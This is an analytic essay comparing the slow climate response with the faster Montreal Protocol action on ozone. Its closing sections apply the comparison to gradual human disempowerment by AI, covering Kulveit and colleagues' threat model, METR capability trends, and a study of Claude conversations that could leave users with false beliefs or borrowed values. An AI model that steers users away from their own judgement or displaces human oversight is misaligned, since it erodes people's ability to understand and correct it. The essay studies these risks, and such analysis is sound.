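Ohio passed a renewable energy target almost unanimously in 2008, froze it in 2014 and cut it sharply in 2019 with a law that also subsidised ageing nuclear and coal plants. Prosecutors later showed that the utility FirstEnergy and its affiliates had paid about $60 million to a group controlled by the speaker of the Ohio House, who received a 20-year prison sentence. Opponents in Kansas acted too late to stop the growth of wind power. When legislators made the state's target voluntary in 2015, wind already supplied about a quarter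 of the state's electricity, and companies kept building wind farms.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, the largest US climate law so far, was meant to create the same kind of momentum nationally. It offered tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories instead of taxing carbon. The University of Toronto's *Existential Politics*, a summary of a later book by Jessica Green, describes the owners of green assets as still few and politically weak. The law was likely to give them many more allies. Much of the new investment went to Republican districts, and 21 House Republicans asked their party in March 2025 to keep the credits.

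Nearly all of these legislators then voted for the July 2025 law that cut back the tax credits. It ended the credit for electric cars bought after September 2025. New wind and solar projects can now claim a credit only if they started construction by early July 2026 or are running by the end of 2027. Three years was probably too short for the new industries to become as powerful as the old ones, but party loyalty also mattered. The government was by then going further than the largest American oil company had asked, since ExxonMobil's chief executive had publicly advised Trump in 2024 to stay in the Paris Agreement.

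In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rescinded its 2009 "endangerment finding" that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. The finding had required the EPA to limit emissions from cars and was the basis for its rules for power stations. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes a further repeal of emissions rules as groundwork for the agency to stop regulating greenhouse gases altogether, if the courts allow it.

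States, cities and environmental groups sued, but the case has moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a blog post by an opponent of climate regulation, reports that in July the appeals court in Washington had still not set a date for the main written arguments. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026) reports that later that month about 20 of the states asked for a pause so that the EPA would have to redo part of its analysis. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) found that the government's next step might be delayed too.

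A future president could restore the finding, though writing new rules would take years. If the Supreme Court decides that the EPA never had the power to make it, only Congress could grant that power.

### Places without much of an industry

Incumbent resistance is only part of the explanation, because countries that produce no fossil fuels have also been slow to act. Switzerland has no coal mines or oil fields, yet in 2021 its voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised the price of petrol and flights. They approved a net-zero law two years later, after the government replaced the new taxes with subsidies.

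The French government planned to raise fuel taxes in January 2019, by about 6.5 cents a litre for diesel. Hundreds of thousands of people in yellow vests blocked roads in protest. Many lived in places where they could not get to work without a car, and they resented a recent tax cut for the rich. Public opposition was enough to make the government cancel the increase, without the need for pressure from oil companies.

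Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018. Oil companies spent about $30 million against the fee and very little against the tax, but the tax did slightly worse, with 41% in favour compared with 43%. The comparison is rough because the proposals differed and some environmental groups opposed the tax. It still suggests that many people vote against higher fuel prices even when opponents spend little on persuading them.

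Cheap energy matters even more in poorer countries. Most of the growth in emissions since 1990 has come from Asia, above all China, where coal power brought factories and electric light to hundreds of millions of people. American lobbyists had little to do with that. China also has powerful coal companies, but its government had good reasons to want the electricity regardless of their influence.

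Drivers and steelworkers are partly incumbents too, since they depend on the present arrangement, and car and oil companies helped to make them dependent. But if everyone who buys petrol counts as an incumbent, no evidence could disprove the claim that incumbents slowed the response.

### How many years?

The American record allows a rough estimate of the delay.

| Year | National proposal | Result |
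|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Energy tax | Died in the Senate |
| 2003 | Cap and trade | Lost in the Senate, 43–55 |
| 2005 | Cap and trade, second version | Lost in the Senate, 38–60 |
| 2008 | Cap and trade, new bill | Blocked in the Senate |
| 2009–10 | Waxman–Markey | Passed the House, no Senate vote |
| 2022 | Inflation Reduction Act | Passed, then cut back in 2025 |

That is six serious attempts in 29 years, or about one every six years. If each had a 42% chance, Congress would need 2.4 attempts on average to pass a law (1 / 0.42). At 55%, it would need 1.8. The difference of about 0.6 attempts comes to a little over three years.

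Three years is probably too low an estimate of the industry's total effect, because it counts direct lobbying but not the advertising, the commissioned studies or the repeals. A decade is plausible for the United States, but no study supports that figure. Blaming the industry for all 29 years would go too far, since several of the bills would probably have failed even without its opposition.

Fossil fuel interests have affected emissions less than they have affected laws. The Waxman–Markey bill would have required US emissions to be 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. Not counting the dip during the pandemic, emissions reached that level a year or two late without the bill, largely because power companies replaced coal with cheap gas. The bill's later targets were much stricter, and the country is not on course to meet them.

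Nobody has made even a rough global estimate of this kind. The United States produced about a sixth of the world's fossil CO2 in 2009, so a delay of a few years there would not by itself have delayed the global peak in emissions by much. The indirect effects could have been larger. An American carbon price in 2010 might have made solar panels and batteries cheaper sooner and left China with a weaker excuse for waiting, but the lobbying studies cannot show whether it would have.

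## Why was the response to ozone loss faster?

Ozone loss, like climate change, was a global harm that built up slowly and that people could not see. Two chemists warned about it in 1974, and governments agreed on binding cuts 13 years later. By 1994 the amount of ozone-destroying gas in the air had started to fall. Governments also faced uncertain science, reluctant neighbours and hostile companies in this case, so it helps test the three explanations for the climate delay.

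### From spray cans to Montreal

Ozone is a form of oxygen found mostly in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers first put in refrigerators because the alternatives were flammable or poisonous. Spray cans later became their largest use.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, realised that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

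Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Because some CFCs last a century or more, they accumulate much as CO2 does.

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2007) describes how quickly Americans reacted. Americans, who used nearly half the world's CFCs, soon cut their purchases of spray cans by more than half. In 1978 the EPA banned CFCs from all but essential sprays, while European governments mostly relied on voluntary codes. The American effort then stalled under President Reagan. In 1982 US delegates to the international talks said they would not have supported the spray-can ban if they had known in 1977 what they knew by then.

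In 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that contained no binding cuts to CFCs. The same year, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. In September 1987 negotiators in Montreal agreed to halve CFC use by 1998 and to freeze the use of halons, related gases found in fire extinguishers. The United States had proposed cutting CFC use by 95%, and the Europeans had proposed freezing it.

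Halving emissions of such long-lived gases would still have let them accumulate in the atmosphere. In London in 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and two years later they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

### How much faster was it?

The fairest start date for the climate lag is 1979, when Charney's group gave a sound estimate of the warming and a reason not to wait. Molina and Rowland's paper meets roughly the same standard. It explained how the damage would happen and why it would last. A 1971 estimate had already suggested that each 1% loss of ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

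| Step | Ozone | Years after 1974 | Climate | Years after 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention without binding cuts | 1985 | 11 | 1992 | 13 |
| Governments agree on binding cuts | 1987 | 13 | 1997 | 18 |
| Binding cuts take force | 1989 | 15 | 2005 | 26 |
| Amount in the air starts to fall | 1994 | 20 | Not by December 2026 | 47 and counting |

The first steps took almost as long for ozone as for climate. The main difference came later, when governments tightened the ozone treaty and carried it out. Dating the climate warning to 1965 instead of 1979 would add 14 years to each climate figure, making the early climate steps look much slower than those for ozone too.

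### A treaty before the proof

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and some thought unusual winds might explain it. A large assessment in 1986 had concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause serious ozone loss, but the Ozone Trends Panel, set up by NASA, did not identify CFCs as the main cause of the hole until March 1988.

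Governments also signed the climate convention before the IPCC attributed any warming to people, so early proof can't explain why the ozone response was faster. American law helped the ozone response by requiring less than proof. From 1977, the EPA could restrict a substance if its effect on the ozone layer "may reasonably be anticipated" to endanger health.

Public recognition of the two problems differed more. Sunstein points out that skin cancer and the loss of a protective shield are easy to picture, and that giving up spray cans took little sacrifice. Nobody could give up petrol as easily. The ozone hole also caught the public's imagination. But Europeans had access to the same science and were much less interested, so a vivid danger was not enough to produce strong policy everywhere.

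### Why countries joined

The Montreal Protocol made it expensive for countries to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later also goods that contained them, such as refrigerators, so a country outside the treaty risked losing export markets. Companies also gained less by moving CFC production to a non-member, because they could not sell the CFCs back to members.

Penalties of this kind work badly when a treaty has few members, which is the main difficulty with Nordhaus's climate club. The Montreal negotiators therefore required at least 11 countries that together used two-thirds of the world's CFCs to ratify the treaty before it took effect, so the group was already large when its trade rules began. Every country has since joined, which makes it hard to measure how much the threat of penalties mattered.

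Poorer countries had a different objection. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used more than 90% of the CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years before their cuts began, and in 1990 the richer members agreed to a fund to help pay for the change. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The fund still operates, and members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the treaty. Nearly half of that is unspent money from earlier years. Two weeks later, the Antalya climate conference ended without an overall decision. But members in Kigali also had disputes, and failed to agree on new stations to monitor the gases.

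### Why DuPont changed sides

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest producer of CFCs. It first responded much as the oil companies later did. A senior executive told a Senate panel that the theory was "purely speculative", and the industry ran a publicity campaign against it. But in 1986 DuPont supported an international freeze on CFC emissions, and in March 1988, within weeks of the Ozone Trends Panel's findings, it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

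Sunstein thinks the reasons remain unclear, but DuPont's commercial position explains a lot. CFCs were not very profitable and brought in only about 2% of its revenue. A few chemical companies made most of the world's supply and had the skills to make the replacements, whereas an oil company can't switch to wind power so easily.

DuPont also needed a ban to create a market for CFC replacements. If a replacement costs three times as much as a CFC, nobody will buy it while CFCs are legal. If only the United States bans CFCs, American producers lose customers to foreign rivals who still sell them. But if nearly every country bans them, all those customers need a replacement, and the company with the best one can earn more than before. So DuPont argued for a treaty with as many members as possible, to keep CFC production from moving to countries outside it.

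The availability of substitutes doesn't fully explain why governments could act, because the prospect of regulation also led companies to develop them. DuPont stopped its research on substitutes around 1980, when the threat of regulation faded, and resumed it in 1986. Sunstein also credits the earlier American restrictions, which gave companies a reason to innovate and left them with less to lose from a treaty. Progress on substitutes in turn made further regulation easier.

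Britain's position changed in a similar way. Its government was close to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large CFC producer with valuable exports, and opposed strict controls for years. European officials accused the Americans of "scare-mongering" and suspected that US companies had secretly developed substitutes. By 1990 ICI saw a business opportunity in substitutes, and the European Community was pressing for a complete phase-out. This is good evidence that producers' interests mattered, though the science had also become much stronger by then.

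### Was Montreal simply a better bargain?

Sunstein offers a simpler explanation for the American position. The Montreal Protocol looked like an excellent deal for the United States, and Kyoto looked like a bad one. In 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 to ask Reagan for strong action on ozone. Ten years later it voted 95 to 0 against a treaty like Kyoto.

The EPA estimated the costs and benefits of the Montreal Protocol's cuts for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars.

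| | United States acts alone | All members act |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,373 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net benefits | 1,352 | 3,554 |

If the United States had acted alone on ozone, it would have gotten back about $65 for every dollar it spent, so on that figure it had no reason to free ride. In the ten-country climate example, a country that acts alone gets back only 20 cents per dollar.

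The United States still had good reason to want a treaty. With no controls, the EPA expected half the ozone layer to be gone by 2100. American cuts alone would have reduced the loss only to 49%, because other countries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals was growing. The treaty would limit the loss to 1.2%.

The benefits are much less certain than the table suggests. They come mostly from preventing more than five million skin cancer deaths by 2165. Sunstein also gives a rough estimate of about $1,130 billion in benefits for the whole world, based on a Canadian study that runs only to 2060. The estimate for the United States alone is three times as large, so the two must rest on very different assumptions. But the cuts would still have been worthwhile even if the EPA had overstated the benefits of the United States acting alone by a factor of 60.

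Sunstein reports that some of the most influential analyses of the Kyoto Protocol found a net loss for the United States even if every country complied. He argues that officials believed those numbers, but he does not endorse them. He thinks a better-designed climate treaty, with developing countries and emissions trading, would benefit the world.

In a reply to Sunstein, the environmental lawyer Magraw (2008) objected that comparing ozone loss with climate change plays down how different the problems are, since many more activities cause climate change and the remedies have to go much further. Magraw also doubted that cost-benefit analysis is reliable. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, were more sympathetic to Sunstein. They agreed that a worldwide emissions price or trading system would make cuts cheaper, but added that it would do little to change which countries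 benefit from those cuts. A country that expects little damage from warming would still have a weak reason to join.

Sunstein is probably right that officials saw Montreal as a much better deal than Kyoto, but their view of the costs depended partly on industry resistance. American senators got some of their cost figures for Kyoto from studies the oil industry had paid for, whereas the chemical industry had largely stopped fighting by 1987. Sunstein himself says the lack of serious industry opposition signalled to people that the ozone treaty would be cheap.

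In its analysis of ozone loss, the EPA also used a lower discount rate than climate analysts did, so it gave considerable weight to cancers that would occur long after everyone involved had died. A similar rate would have made CO2 cuts look better too.

### Still waiting for the ozone layer

Countries have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, but the ozone layer has not recovered. Ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

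The Antarctic date is 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning and 79 years after the treaty. Most of that wait is physical, because the CFCs already released take decades to break down.

The ozone hole varies so much from year to year that a single year is little evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). A year later the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the US weather and ocean agency, attributes this to unusually strong polar winds, which kept the air cold enough for the clouds that speed up ozone destruction. The hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chlorine and bromine had been at their 2000 levels.

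Recovery could also take longer than planned. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use to make other chemicals, because negotiators expected only about 0.5% to leak and production to decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports on a study that found that about 3.6% leaks and that this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024. The study estimates that these leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, to 2073. It must define recovery differently from WMO, since its date without the delay would be about 2066, while WMO's is 2040.

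### What one comparison can't separate

The ozone case shows that governments can bring a global, invisible and slowly accumulating harm under control in less than half a century. It cannot show which cause of the climate delay mattered most, because the two cases differ in too many ways. CFCs had a few producers and a limited set of uses, whereas fossil fuels supply most of the world's energy, and whole regions and governments depend on the income from them. The ozone fund spends a few hundred million dollars a year at most, while the goal that governments set in 2024 for climate finance to developing countries is $300 billion a year by 2035. Skin cancer was also easier to picture than a rise in average temperature, and the United States expected to gain much more from acting on ozone than on climate.

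The ozone treaty's later extension to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) is a closer comparison. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with HFCs, which do not destroy ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol through the Kigali Amendment. HFCs do harm by warming the planet, which is as gradual and hard to picture as the harm from CO2. But like the CFC industry, the HFC industry has few producers and has replacements ready to sell, and the treaty already had trade rules and a fund.

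The US Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Governments can evidently act fairly quickly against a cause of warming when its producers have something else to sell. But one year of decline is not yet a sustained fall, and HFCs cause only a small part of the warming. The comparison also can't show whether the industry's structure mattered more than the treaty's trade rules and funding, because all three were present for HFCs.

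## Could AI-driven disempowerment weaken the means of correcting it?

CFCs and carbon dioxide do little direct harm to the institutions that have to control them. Parliaments can still pass laws and factories can still change their products as these gases build up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different because people would be losing the influence they need to correct the problem. They reason from incentives and history and have not measured any such loss.

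### Why economies, cultures and states serve people

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Firms need workers, so people earn money, and firms compete to make what those people want to buy. People also steer the economy on purpose, for example by striking or boycotting a company. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy's dependence on people matters more than these deliberate acts. This dependence is also easier to overlook, because nobody has seen an economy without it.

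They apply the same reasoning to culture and the state. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its own followers tended to die out with them. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler who ruins the workforce collects less tax, and soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the harder ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody has to know what to calculate. AI may eventually do both, and firms would have strong reasons to let it. A skilled worker takes years to train, while a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its computers can handle. Employers also have to pay taxes and follow safety rules for staff, but not for software. A company that requires human approval for every decision could lose customers to a faster rival.

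If wages then shrink, households spend less and firms have less reason to make what people want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Automated police do not refuse orders. An ideology that AI systems spread could outlast the people it harms.

The nearest precedent for a state that depends less on its citizens is an oil exporter that needs little tax from them and can ignore them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. A government can therefore keep serving people after much of its income stops depending on them, at least where good institutions came first. Norway is only a partial test, because Norwegians still pay taxes and staff the government and the army.

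### How one loss leads to another

One part of society might correct a failure in another. If AI took most of the jobs, for example, voters could make the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income.

That would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their work or taxes. Letting the government shield people from manipulative AI content has a similar drawback, because it gives officials more power over what voters see and hear.

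Tobacco companies used their profits for decades to shape laws and public attitudes, and companies that gain from replacing people with AI could do the same. The usual checks might therefore fail, though this isn't certain. Governments did eventually restrict tobacco, but they did so when they still needed the votes and taxes of the people they were protecting.

This is why Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". They think people can still intervene now, but say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

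### When a threat weakens the response

The essay *Disempowerment spirals* uses the term for a general pattern in which a threat reduces somebody's capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat grow and reduce that capacity further. When a criminal gang takes over a city, it frightens witnesses and bribes the police, and each success makes the next one easier. HIV similarly weakens the immune system that would otherwise fight it.

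The essay divides the capacity to respond into reasoning, coordination and implementation, which closely match noticing a harm, agreeing on a remedy and enforcing it. AI could affect all three. People who get their news through AI systems might be slower to notice a problem with those systems. Voters who each hear a different, personalised account of events might find it harder to agree. A ministry that relies on AI would struggle to enforce a limit on using it.

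People can lose the ability to contain a growing threat long before they lose all their power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that containing a threat takes 20 units of effort a year and people have 100 available. The effort needed grows by 20% a year. If people's capacity stays at 100, they have almost nine years before the threat outgrows it. If the threat also removes 10% of their remaining capacity each year, they have less than six. They would still have about 55 units at that point, which is why having a lot of influence left is weak evidence of safety.

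The effort needed to address climate change has also grown, because the required emissions cuts have become steeper. But warming has so far left most of the means of correcting it intact, and some have improved. Governments have better satellites and much cheaper solar panels than they did in 1979.

There are exceptions. A poor country that has to rebuild after repeated floods has less money for anything else. Politics can also weaken the response. Scientific American reports that the Mauna Loa observatory, where Keeling began his measurements, could lose its funding under a US budget proposal for 2027. That would make the problem harder to notice, but the cause would be a political decision rather than the warming itself. A later government could reopen the observatory, but the gap in the record would be permanent.

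### How do the speeds compare?

The concentration of CO2 has risen by about a third since 1965. *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues, gives the forecast of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, for 2026: an average of 429.4 parts per million at Mauna Loa. Working backwards from the paper's average increases for each decade gives about 321 parts per million in 1965.

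Warming depends on how far CO2 has risen above its pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million. That excess has grown faster in percentage terms than total CO2, from about 41 to 149 parts per million, but it has still taken roughly 33 years to double. NOAA's *Trends in CO2, CH4, N2O, SF6* (2026) shows that CO2 rose only 0.4% between June 2025 and June 2026.

AI capability is growing far faster. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives them software tasks and measures each task's length by how long skilled people take to do it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Time horizons grow about tenfold a year, according to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a post about an earlier METR update, which means they double about every 3.6 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that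 models were still improving quickly in November 2026.

The growth rate seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate may not last. *metr time horizons now 10x year* estimated that horizons grew only about threefold a year before 2024 and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

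None of these figures measures lost influence. CO2 directly causes the harm that climate policy is meant to prevent, whereas a time horizon measures what a model can do in a test. A model that can handle tasks ten times as long has not taken ten times as much power from anyone, because people lose influence only when somebody hands AI a job, a budget or a decision.

Several things slow that step. A company can't rely on a system that fails half the time, and real work is messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Models are also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged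 none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Laws and habits add to the delay. Many decisions legally require a doctor, a judge or a company director, and managers take time to reorganise their offices. People also keep their votes and savings when they lose their jobs.

But a delay between capability and influence could also hide the problem. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, AI gradually takes over every task, and wages rise at first but collapse before the last task is automated. This is probably because machines make the remaining human work more valuable while there is plenty of it, but eventually too many workers compete for too few tasks. A government that judged the danger by wages would see good news for years. In 1979, Charney's group similarly warned that thermometers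 could understate the climate problem, because the ocean delays warming.

Better indicators would include labour's share of national income, the share of large business decisions that AI makes, and whether ordinary people can still understand new laws. Economists already measure the first, but researchers would have to develop most of the others. Until they do, nobody can say how fast people are losing influence to AI, or whether they have lost much.

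The comparison of speeds does support the modest conclusion that officials could easily be writing rules for AI systems that companies have already replaced. Governments took eleven years to get from Charney's report to an international assessment that they had approved themselves. If AI time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, they would grow a hundredfold during even a two-year delay.

### What would remain if AI deployment stopped?

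Warming would more or less stop if CO2 emissions did, but carbon lock-in keeps the emissions going. Similarly, if every government banned new uses of AI tomorrow, how much more influence would people lose because of what they had already done?

Nobody has measured this, so the table is an analysis by analogy and not a research finding.

| What would remain | Why it would last | Could people reverse it? |
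|---|---|---|
| Published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Anyone who has downloaded them can keep and copy them | No, but governments could restrict their use |
| Lost skills | Fewer people have trained for work they expect AI to do | Yes, over some years, while experienced people can still teach |
| Data centres and their power supply | Investors want their money back | Yes, if somebody accepts the loss |
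| Dependence on AI in administration | Offices have lost staff and built their procedures around software | Yes, if the state keeps trained officials and readable records |

Only the release of a model's weights is strictly irreversible. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the choice between publishing a model and keeping it behind a company's own service as one of the early decisions that shape everything built later. But a published model still needs computers and electricity to run, and it matters less once better models replace it. Releasing it therefore does not commit people to a fixed loss of influence the way emitting a tonne of CO2 commits them to some warming.

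Money already spent is a weaker commitment. Jedlička uses railways to show how an early choice can steer a whole industry, but people can also undo such choices. The United States once had more than twenty incompatible track widths and eventually settled on one standard.

Skills could begin to disappear before AI can do the work. A student who expects software to replace translators in ten years has good reason not to become one. If many students think the same way, employers will soon have fewer translators to hire, which gives them more reason to use the software. Under the imagined ban, higher wages would gradually draw people back into the profession, much as oceans and plants remove CO2 after emissions stop. This recovery would be much harder if the last good teachers had already retired.

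Administration is the most worrying case, because a government that had handed its tax collection, benefits and legal drafting to AI would need those same systems to plan their replacement. Closing a coal plant, by contrast, does not disable the ministry that orders the closure. Kulveit and colleagues expect that human reviewers might need more AI to understand what the existing systems had decided. Keeping some offices able to work without AI would cost money every year and look wasteful until the government needed them.

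In 2026 the committed loss is probably small, because people still do most of the work and hold the positions of authority. The loss would grow as they gave up those roles, even if each decision to do so looked sensible.

### Would people put up with it?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues', in which feedback always makes the problem worse and hardly anyone fights back. Jedlička expects people who lose their jobs or their independence to organise, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812. People who make their living from AI would organise too, which could lead to open conflict.

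Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to take different paths because their institutions differ so much. That makes a worldwide, permanent loss of influence less likely. People might also react before the most powerful systems exist. If enough of them believed the forecasts of disempowerment, they could force a change of course and prove the forecasts wrong. Jedlička calls a social upheaval of this kind, set off by the expectation of advanced AI, a "social singularity".

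This is a good criticism of the scenario as a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss countermeasures, such as taxing AI revenue and requiring human oversight, but they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. They say little about how political conflict might change the outcome, and mention revolt mainly as something AI could help a government prevent.

But history is a less reliable guide to the later stages. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, and an uprising can succeed if soldiers refuse to put it down. Both would be much less effective if AI replaced workers and soldiers. The machine-breakers lived in an economy that could not run without human labour, and even their direct impact was often short-lived. Jedlička's examples are therefore better evidence that people will resist early than that late resistance will succeed.

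Jedlička concedes much of this. Societies have recovered from earlier shocks, but that does not guarantee they would recover from this one, and a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička also allows that disempowerment might proceed for a long time, much as Kulveit and colleagues describe, before unrest broke out. By then, it might be too late for people to regain control.

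Mobilisation can also hinder a correction. In France, for example, the yellow vests stopped a fuel tax. People who relied on AI for companionship, medical advice or a monthly income might protest just as hard against limits on AI.

Differences between countries could be more useful, because a country that adopted AI slowly would keep more of its skilled workers and human-run offices, and others could learn from it if they wanted to turn back. But adopting AI slowly might leave that country poorer and militarily weaker. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the most powerful economies could be those whose people have the least influence.

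### Can people lose power and still live well?

Other critics accept that people might lose influence relative to AI but doubt that this would be bad for them. Industrialisation reduced the power of the aristocracy, yet many aristocrats still lived comfortably. Retired people do little paid work and still live on savings and pensions, because the law protects what they own. If AI made the economy much larger, people could own only a small share of it and still be richer than they are today. Some of these critics add that AI systems might have interests that deserve weight.

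People could receive a much smaller share of an economy's income and still be richer. Suppose they receive all of its income of 100 today. If the economy grows to 10,000 and they receive only 5% of it, they get 500, five times as much as before. Kulveit and colleagues accept that something like this could happen, and call it relative disempowerment.

They also describe how it could become absolute. AI companies would need land, energy and raw materials, and could outbid people for them. If these became ten times as expensive, the people with an income of 500 could buy only half as much as before. Entertainment might be almost free while housing and food became harder to afford. A government could prevent this by reserving land and energy for people, but only if it still had a reason to act in their interest.

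The critics are right that losing relative power does not by itself make anyone poorer. Their examples are less reassuring about whether people could fix the arrangement if it began to harm them. Pensioners can count on the law partly because they vote, and partly because the people who run the courts and pay the taxes have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Aristocrats lost power to other people, in a society that still depended on human work. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might keep the vote and own valuable shares, but the government could function without them, and they would have to trust it to respect their votes and property.

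## Which causes of the climate delay would recur with AI?

Even if people can still correct a loss of influence to AI, they could be slow to do so, as they were with climate change. Of the three causes of the climate delay, the collective-action problem seems most likely to recur, because companies and states gain so much from staying ahead of one another. Slow recognition and incumbent resistance will probably recur only in part. Americans were already worried about AI in 2026, and the industry's campaign groups did poorly in that year's elections. But nobody has a good way to measure how much influence people have lost, and the industry may get stronger.

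### No Mauna Loa for influence

Keeling could track global CO2 from one mountain because the gas mixes through the air and a part per million means the same thing everywhere. Human influence has no comparable unit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sketches a scale from 0 (no meaningful human agency) to 1 (strong human influence), but only as shorthand. Using it would first require deciding which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

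Kulveit and colleagues propose separate measures for the economy, culture and politics. Each has an obvious practical difficulty.

| Area | Some proposed measures | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted apart from labour and capital; how much AI systems spend without supervision | National accounts treat software as capital |
| Culture | Share of popular content that AI mainly created; how common and how deep people's relationships with AI are | People often don't say that they used AI |
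| Politics | Complexity of new laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and policing; whether democratic methods still change outcomes | Laws can get more complex for other reasons |

They also want researchers to watch how power moves between these areas, for example by tracking how much AI is used in lobbying. Nearly all of these measures have the unsolved problem that they can't distinguish AI use that increases a person's influence from AI use that reduces it. A minister who uses AI to find mistakes in a bill may gain influence, while one who signs whatever the AI drafts loses it, but a statistic on AI use in government would count both the same way.

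The largest attempt so far to measure disempowerment looks at individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or lead them to adopt value judgements that were not really their own or to act against their values. Some users, for instance, asked Claude to write romantic messages word for word and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me".

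Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have started rating conversations, or users may have come to trust the AI more.

The study measures something narrower than the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would not count someone as disempowered if they lost a job to AI but understood what had happened and acted on their own values. Losing a skill would count only if the person needed it to see the world accurately or act on their values. Because the researchers saw only conversations, they mostly measured potential rather than actual harm.

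But they also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This could make disempowerment harder to recognize than smoke or flooded streets, because people may not complain about advice they enjoy.

### Why are 1.5 million jobs missing?

Employment has much better statistics, but they still leave the cause of any shortfall in jobs uncertain. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. The report estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their 2005–2019 growth trend had continued. The researchers write that companies are never hiring these workers, rather than laying them off.

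The country has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have if the old trend had continued. Employers have shed about 700,000 of these jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The other 800,000 jobs in the gap were never created, so more than half of the gap depends on the assumption that the trend would have continued.

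The researchers mention AI as one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. NPR gave its interview with the institute's president a more confident title, *AI is making it hard for young people to find work* (Martin, 2026).

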